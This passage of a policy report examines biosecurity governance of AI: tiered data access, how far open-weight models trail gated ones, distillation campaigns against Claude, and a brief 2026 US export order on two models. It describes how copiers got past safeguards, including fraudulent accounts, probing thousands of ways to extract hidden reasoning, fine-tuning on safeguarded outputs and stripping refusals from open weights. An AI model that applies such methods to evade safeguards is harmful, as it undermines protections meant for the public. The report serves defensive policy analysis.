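The levels apply only to new data because nobody can take back what is already public, which limits what they could have done about Evo 2. Both teams that retrained it used public sequences, and Wei and colleagues collected more than 10 million distinct sequences of human viruses from one public repository. Putting new sequences behind a level 1 check would add little protection when a virus family is already so well represented in public data.

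The case is much stronger for measurements of what a mutation does to a virus. Laboratories have to produce these one experiment at a time, and a model can't easily infer them from DNA alone. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices, while the Protein Data Bank, its main source of data, cost about $12 billion to build. AlphaFold 3's rivals could use that collection freely, but a dangerous model would be harder to copy if its data were private. NTI's framework similarly suggests that developers restrict training data instead of weights.

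But nobody knows whether models will keep needing such measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise from sequences. The influenza result from BioRiskEval and the AIDO.DNA-7B result from ViroBench are both weak evidence that they can. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but are uncertain, and add that AI agents could help assemble new datasets from information scattered through published papers.

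The proposal classifies data by virus family and by what a model could learn from it, rather than by a list of named species. This approach fits the evidence well, because retraining worked best across closely related viruses. Restricting data on one species would therefore achieve little if data on its relatives stayed open.

Controlling data could also make it safer to publish models. If the material needed to retrain a model for harm were out of reach, the developer would have less reason to withhold the weights, and most biologists could use the model without vetting. But restricted data also make it harder for outsiders to judge what a model can do. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns of this problem when a company or state trains a model on data nobody else can see.

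### The burden on outbreak research

As drafted, level 1 of Bloomfield and colleagues' restrictions covers every new sequence of a virus that infects a plant, animal or fungus, although they call the restrictions narrow. A laboratory tracking a tomato virus would have to put its new sequences behind managed access. The checks at that level are light, but many laboratories would have to run them.

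The upper levels could restrict routine medical work. Suppose a laboratory measures how well antibodies from vaccinated people bind to new variants of influenza, which helps show whether the vaccine still works. Influenza belongs to a virus family with pandemic potential, and the draft lists antibody binding among its examples of level 4 data. Vaccine researchers elsewhere might then need screening in advance, and could analyse the results only inside the secure system. Similar measurements appear at level 3, so two committees might classify the same project differently.

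Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for subjective judgement. They criticise existing US policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen, but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They describe the levels as preliminary and expect the Board to replace them with lists of virus families, data types and quantities, which would make the rules much less subjective.

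Some of the suggested security measures would be intrusive or might get in the way of research. Level 3 includes tracking how each user types and moves the cursor, which needs months of data on that person to work. It also includes planting convincing false records to expose intruders, though Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that honest researchers might use one by accident. Level 4 adds facial recognition. Secure systems with enough computing power to train AI are also expensive, so the proposal asks Congress to pay for a shared one and let fees cover part of the running costs.

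*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* observes that the pressure to share data quickly during an outbreak conflicts with tiered controls. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, but they don't say who would declare one or how fast. The first few sequences from a cluster of unexplained illness may be the most useful, and they arrive before anyone knows that the cluster is significant. A safer rule for public health would exempt new sequences from the start and restrict only the later experiments on what mutations do. The outbreak exemption also can't be reversed, because data published during an outbreak stay public afterwards. Over time, the scheme would protect least against the kinds of pathogens that have caused recent pandemics.

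### Policy in 2026

In the United States, the proposal competes with a push to make more data available to AI. The White House announced the Genesis Mission in late 2025 to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. Righetti and colleagues expect such investment to bring large benefits but warn that it could also spread dual-use data. They urge policymakers to develop the data levels further.

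The two aims needn't conflict if the government builds the controls into the system it uses for sharing data. In an Engineering Biology Research Consortium memo proposing a single data-use agreement, Judd (2026) also asks policymakers for a managed-access network that would link existing repositories and use common data labels. The network is mainly meant to make scattered data easier to use, but it could also apply stricter checks to a small fraction of its records at much less cost than a separate biosecurity system.

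If Congress doesn't act, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the National Institutes of Health write the first version of the rules. It could enforce them through its grants, but companies that take no government money could ignore them, and so could foreign laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast interview with Pannu and Doni Bloomfield, the case for the United States moving first is that it generates most of the high-tier data. American rules could therefore cover much of the new material at first, although a single laboratory abroad could still publish a comparable dataset.

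## Open-weight models as substitutes for gated ones

AlphaFold 3's rivals and the retraining of Evo 2 show that people can sometimes get around a restriction on a single tool. How well a broader restriction works also depends on how many comparable tools are already freely available, and on how soon freely available general models match those that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for approved users.

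### How many risky tools are open

Bengio and colleagues cite the 2025 risk index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. NTI's framework also drew on the index. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team assessed 57 leading tools and rated 13 of them "Red". It rated another 15 "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up. The fully open-source share of the "Red" tools, 61.5%, is therefore only eight tools.

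The 57 tools in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) were chosen from the frontier of the field, out of 1,131 found in 76 countries, so the 23% doesn't apply to biological AI as a whole. The score also combined what a tool can do with how mature and available it is, so being open may have helped push a tool into the Red group. The 61.5% would then be partly a product of the scoring.

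Chan and colleagues, who put the total at 1,107 tools, report that the same index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility. Developers of the more worrying tools were apparently no more likely to restrict access to them. About 47 of the 57 had at least one open-source component.

Bengio and colleagues' other figure, that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguard, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In the 2025 announcement of its dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov write of "over 360 models" and "fewer than 3%", which means about 11 models at most. In a larger 2026 count of 1,196 models released since September 2024, Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 3.2%, or about 38 models. Nearly all leading general models, such as GPT-5.2, had safeguards, and they made up more than half of the 38. Among the specialised biological models, 1.4%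 had safeguards, or roughly 17 models.

Many biological models do nothing that needs a safeguard, so these low figures are less alarming than they look. But they also overstate how well safeguarded models are protected, because Epoch AI counts the removal of dangerous training data as a safeguard, and people with the weights can reverse that by retraining.

Only 23% of the 1,196 models have downloadable weights, while 58% have public code for running them and 46% have public training data. Another 3.8% are available only through an API. Most of these models are small, so withholding the weights offers little protection if the code and data are public. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on good data than on computing power. The supply of open tools could still shrink. NTI (2026) describes open-source biological AI as active but notes that the Chinese company Alibaba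 may be moving towards closed releases.

### How far open general models trail

For someone refused access to GPT-Rosalind or Mythos, the nearest substitute is an open-weight general model. Researchers usually measure how far such a model lags behind closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. The measured lag depends heavily on which tests they use.

Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, uses a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

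1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Other estimates are narrower. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only cybersecurity. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier closed models' scores.

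| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Open models measured | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | The best since January, on average | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Leading open models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
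| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are all Chinese models. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The shorter estimates are probably a little optimistic about open models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with closed models released about two months earlier. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included some that outside developers could not have trained on, found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) also points out that Epoch AI's four-month estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind and thought its benchmark scores overstated its practical ability.

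There is no clear trend either. The cybersecurity gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI estimated for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. UK AISI and CAISI jointly compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards were switched off. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 other tasks, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in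 on about 20, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Their ability in biology

None of these lags is specific to biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that closed models are about four months ahead, but doesn't tie the figure to a biology test. SecureBio could estimate the lag for biology, since it now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index calculated the same way as Epoch AI's general index.

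In the meantime, CAISI's natural science results give some indication. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved. FrontierScience contains research-style and olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Opus 4.6 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
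| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to both closed models in science but far behind GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. The general estimate of an eight-month lag may therefore overstate the lag in answering scientific questions. But scores on GPQA-Diamond are now so near the maximum that the test can hardly separate strong models, and neither science test requires a model to design a protein or run a long project.

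Open models also refuse far less often. In SecureBio's tests of 52 models, even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the prompts that models should refuse when they come from the public. SecureBio concludes that the best safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" while capable, permissive open models are freely available. This goes further than the evidence, because the tests didn't measure the quality of the answers. Advice from an open model is a few months behind the frontier, which makes no difference for questions that last year's models already answered well but could matter a lot for the hardest work.

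### Research agents that anyone can download

Research agents are also free to download. Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University, has public code and lets users choose which language model to connect to it. The host of a closed model can still see and block requests, but no host is involved if the user runs an open-weight model on a private computer with open design tools.

How well such a combination works depends mostly on the language model. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on choosing and operating specialised biological tools. The agents managed the first interactions with the tools. Lee and colleagues think this could lower the expertise a malicious user needs, and they recommend next testing whether agents can produce designs, which is harder.

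Small differences between models matter more in agents than in chatbots because an agent's errors accumulate. Suppose a closed model completes each step correctly 95% of the time and an open one 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the work. Over 20 steps, the closed model succeeds 36% of the time and the open one 12%. AISI's results are consistent with this. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, although AISI used fewer of the long ones and treats them as weaker evidence. Gating an agent's underlying model may therefore delay long, autonomous projects longer than it delays advice.

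### What a delay is worth

Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, and its developer keeps that ability behind a gate. Open models catch up after *g* months. Defenders start preparing on the first day and need *d* months. The public is exposed from the time the ability becomes freely available until the defences are ready:

exposed period = *d* − *g*, or zero if *g* is larger

If open models trail by eight months and defences take 12, the exposed period is four months. Without the gate it would be 12 months, so the gate shortens it by two thirds. The table shows the exposed period in months for other values.

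| | Defences take 6 months | Defences take 12 months | Defences take 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models trail by 3 months | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Open models trail by 8 months | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Open models trail by 12 months | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The lag in the top row is close to Raschka's latest figure. At that lag, a gate helps only a little if defences take two years. Once the defences are ready, a longer lag adds no benefit in this calculation. Until then, finishing the defences a month sooner helps exactly as much as holding open models back for another month. A government can pay for faster defences, but it has little influence over when a foreign company publishes its weights.

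The calculation assumes that defenders start work immediately, which requires them to have access to the gated model or at least know what it can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, organisations outside the United States waited about two months to become eligible. A two-month delay for defenders would lengthen the exposed period in the main example from four months to six.

New abilities also keep appearing. In the main example, the public is exposed to each one from the eighth month to the twelfth. If a new dangerous ability appeared every four months, each period of exposure would begin as the previous one ended, and the public would never be fully protected.

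A month also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Mowshowitz writes that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now". Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to 3.5 months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.4 times as long. A short lag can therefore hold back more ability than it used to, although open models also reach a higher level of ability when it ends.

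Computing power is another omission. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 100 times what an ordinary laptop has. An individual may therefore have to wait longer than *g* months for a smaller model that can do the same thing, while a government or well-funded group doesn't.

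This protection is limited because people can rent the computers. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models they resemble. Cost is a better barrier to work that needs thousands of agents at once, or thousands of dollars of computing for each protein, as in Claude's design campaigns, but it does little to stop people from using the many biological tools that are small enough to run cheaply.

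### The case against relying on restriction

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued against restriction as a long-term strategy in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so a capability that only a few companies have today will soon be widely available. Preventing its spread indefinitely would mean controlling more and more people and increasingly ordinary computers. Toner prefers to treat the time before it spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society learns what the capability can do and prepares for everyone to have it. AISI similarly describes the lag in cybersecurity as preparation time for defenders.

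Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more sceptical of restriction itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it is hard to enforce and concentrates powerful systems in a few companies, creating single points of failure. A society that relies on keeping a capability restricted is poorly prepared when someone else gets it. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening defences that limit harm whichever model an attacker uses. For biology, Bengio and colleagues list such defences, including screening DNA orders, better surveillance for new diseases, cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

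Defenders of open science object that restricting open-weight models also takes them away from legitimate users. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that "none of them asked permission". The argument also applies to laboratories. A scientist who holds the weights can keep patient data on site, adapt the model to an unusual organism and repeat an analysis years later on an identical model. AISI worries about open weights but relies on them for some of its own safety research.

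These arguments are weaker against using a gate to delay a capability's spread than against the claim that a gate can keep it scarce permanently, which few supporters of tiered access make. Toner's buffer exists only if the first developer doesn't publish the weights, and publication can't be undone.

Supporters of restriction also reply that a barrier can help even if some people get past it. Using an open-weight model as a research agent takes more skill and effort than opening an app, and some people who might misuse a convenient service will give up or fail. Anthropic's blocks left one bird flu researcher, whom it later banned, with older, weaker models. The operator of another banned platform, however, added a competitor's more permissive model. Gates probably reduce the number of capable users more than they stop the most determined ones, and coding agents are making the remaining steps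 easier.

Much of the disagreement is about how long defences take, which differs between fields. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the repair to every customer. But cleaning the air in public buildings or developing a new class of antiviral drugs takes years, and a lag of three to eight months covers only a small part of that.

Because defences take a long time to build, developers could have reason to restrict models more tightly, since each month of delay matters when an outbreak might kill millions. The long timeline could equally be a reason to spend the money and political effort on the defences instead, because open models will make the restrictions ineffective long before the defences are ready. A developer can do some of both by giving defenders early access to the gated model. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme does this for groups working on outbreak detection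 and DNA screening, but those groups have to use the access to build working defences before open models catch up.

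## Distillation: copying a gated model from its answers

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers still has to send answers to its users, who can save them. Rivals can train their own model on these answers, so some of a gated model's abilities can spread without anyone stealing its weights.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The copier sends the teacher a large set of questions or tasks and keeps the good answers. They then train the student to predict the text of those answers, adjusting its weights until it tends to respond in a similar way to similar questions. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

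An outsider learns less from each answer than the teacher's owner could. In the original 2015 method, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, but an outsider using an API generally sees only the text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He adds that the benefits are uneven, and that a company that hasn't yet built its own training process for a skill can improve enormously by copying a leading model's answers.

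The student also gains more if the copier can see the teacher's reasoning, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In a later note, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that answers without this reasoning would be very hard to train on. Good questions are often harder to get than good answers. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and researchers have seen some teachers' answers make a student worse.

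Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. The student has to make these attempts itself, and they account for most of the computing. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more of this training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that answers from leading models give a student's reasoning a very good start, but that Chinese companies could manage without them. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that gated releases of models like Mythos will cause only a temporary setback, mostly for smaller companies.

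### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell it.

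DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, a form of feedback for reinforcement learning. Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic work. MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. Anthropic didn't list biology or chemistry among the targets, but it did list tool use, which a research agent needs to run design software.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore had to compare accounts, and it found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

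Lambert considered DeepSeek's share too small to matter. He estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. By comparison, one of the training sets for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven companies. Alibaba's alone involved about nine times as many exchanges as all the February campaigns together.

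| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
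| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | None | No count given |

Some of these exchanges may never have become training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests included confidential material that those customers did not know was going to Anthropic.

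### Disputed evidence and government action

All of these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The think tank SCSP, whose *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* covers the earlier disclosures, warns that those are allegations nobody has independently verified. It adds that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that distillation is the cause.

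The US government has made stronger claims. In September, three of its security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

That last claim is doubtful. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, which Lambert thinks left too little time for Fable to have had any effect. Anthropic's September report describes only one company, Zhipu, trying to distil Fable. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train two of its own between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. These problems are a reason to treat the details with caution, though they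 don't clear the companies.

Researchers had already objected when the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations. China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

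After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. That description is accurate, but Anthropic's complaint is mainly about fraudulent accounts and copying without permission.

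The US government has done little to punish the companies. In April it promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) cites a Reuters report that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to be added to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

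By mid-October, the US government had still not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass House bill 8283, which targets model copying. The next day, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule could make it more expensive to train a student model, but it doesn't restrict access to a teacher model's answers.

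### How well the defences work

To defend against distillation, hosts check customers' identities, which makes fraudulent accounts harder to open, and monitor for unusual volumes of requests or many accounts that behave alike. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved answers less useful for training. On Fable, Anthropic also blocks requests that its classifiers identify as distillation, including attempts to extract the summarised reasoning. Usage agreements usually forbid customers from training competing models on the answers.

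The best evidence that safeguards can stop a copier comes from Zhipu, which tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

Other cases are less encouraging. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts. One company, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A high blocking rate therefore gives little protection if the copier can find out what works and repeat it.

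Identity checks have a similar weakness. Uren describes a grey market that gets customers in China past these checks, even ones that require a live person. Students, professors and programmers also pay for this service, so the market doesn't depend on AI companies for its income. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations, which lets a company buy training data without opening any accounts. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought such records.

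Contracts do little against a foreign company using false names. Lambert points out that bans on competitive use have existed for years, and that no host has acted against any of the smaller model builders.

Some defences could also harm honest scientists. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. But a laboratory that asks a model to interpret thousands of gene experiments also sends many similar requests on a narrow subject, as a copier would. If the host mistook the laboratory for a copier and altered its answers, the laboratory could unknowingly publish wrong results. Hosts of scientific models should refuse suspicious requests openly instead, so that a wrongly suspected customer can complain.

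### Whether restricted scientific ability carries over

A copier who uses Fable can't collect its answers to most questions about virology or molecular design, because those requests fall back to Opus 5. Blocking a subject on the public model therefore makes the model's ability in that subject harder to copy. The copier can still save Opus's answers, and some ability may carry over from subjects the host doesn't block.

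Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this kind of copying on hazardous chemistry tasks. Training an open model on answers that another model's safeguards allowed closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted one. Stronger teacher models and more data increased the gain, while answers from less closely related fields produced a much smaller one. Safeguards reduced the gain by about a third compared with training on harmful answers.

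This is a serious weakness for a gate that only blocks dangerous answers. But the study covered only eight tasks, relied mostly on another AI model to grade written answers, and used models that are now old. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting the users of scientific capabilities, but don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

There appears to be no comparable public study of biology. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, but it gives no figures. The chemistry results don't support a claim this strong, since answers from other fields helped much less with chemistry. The copying campaigns also collected Claude's reasoning, which might explain the difference, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the data.

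Anthropic also says that its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models. This must be true of classifiers that run separately on the host's computers. It is less certain for trained refusals, because a student could learn to refuse from examples in the saved answers. No public study seems to have tested this directly. SecureBio found low refusal rates in open-weight models, but that may be because the models' developers did less safety training. If a developer publishes the student's weights, users can remove any refusals that carried over, as Bengio and colleagues point out for open-weight models in general.

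### Why approved accounts become the target

More effective safeguards on public models make an approved account for Mythos or GPT-Rosalind more valuable to anyone trying to copy those models. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. That is encouraging, but few organisations had access, and the Life Sciences Verification Program had only just started.

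Copiers have already exploited schemes meant to help researchers. Anthropic reported in February that educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts, and that it had tightened verification for all three. Copiers have also used credentials stolen from legitimate companies, so a host that vets a laboratory correctly can still end up answering someone who stole the laboratory's credentials.

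A large campaign should be easier to detect in a gated programme. If 300 approved organisations had sent the 16 million exchanges reported in February, each would have averaged more than 53,000, and the host would know which organisations to question. But copying one narrow skill takes much less data. Kaunismaa and colleagues used a tiny fraction of the February volume, and a research agent might produce as many exchanges as they used during an ordinary project. A patient insider could collect them without an unusual rise in use.

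The host could still notice requests that don't fit the approved research, which OpenAI's reviewers already look for. This check works less well for a customer with broad approval, such as a drug company with dozens of projects, unless the host approves each project separately.

Approved users can also leak answers without meaning to. If a laboratory reaches a gated model through another company's software, that company could save the exchanges and sell them, as some resellers already do. OpenAI's ban on sharing GPT-Rosalind with outsiders rules out some of these arrangements. A host could also require approved users to connect directly or through software it has checked, but some laboratories would then have to give up tools they rely on.

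## Government permits for models and their users

The companies that run the schemes described so far can change or end them at any time. A government permit would bind the companies too. The United States had something close to one for 18 days in June 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5.

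### The June 2026 export restriction

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing the licence requirement. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding.

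The dispute was about cybersecurity, not biology. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed nothing dangerous, because several less capable models could produce the same results. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic is right, the restriction failed the substitution test from the start.

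Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and the administration disagreed. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the order on the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, handles such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a reasonable precaution.

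### A new use of export law

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

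BIS often sends private "is-informed" letters of this kind to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The order also treated remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that giving someone remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't clearly have that power already. Under the older view, a developer could offer structured access to scientists abroad without an export licence by keeping the weights at home, but the view behind the June order could require a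 licence to give a foreign scientist an API account.

### What users lost, and how they got it back

Everyone lost access, including Americans whom the order didn't cover. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to also check other software for the models, because an internal tool or autonomous agent might be sending requests to the models on behalf of foreign staff. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

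Biologists probably lost less than programmers did, because at that time Fable 5 already passed almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. They still lost Fable 5 for writing code and for other work that its biology classifier didn't block.

In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what criteria he had used, who could restore access, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

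On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This was tiered access in which the government chose who got the top tier. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

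Four days later, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but wrongly flagged routine coding more often. Anthropic had also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly, and dedicate staff and computing power to joint research.

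### The GPT-5.6 preview

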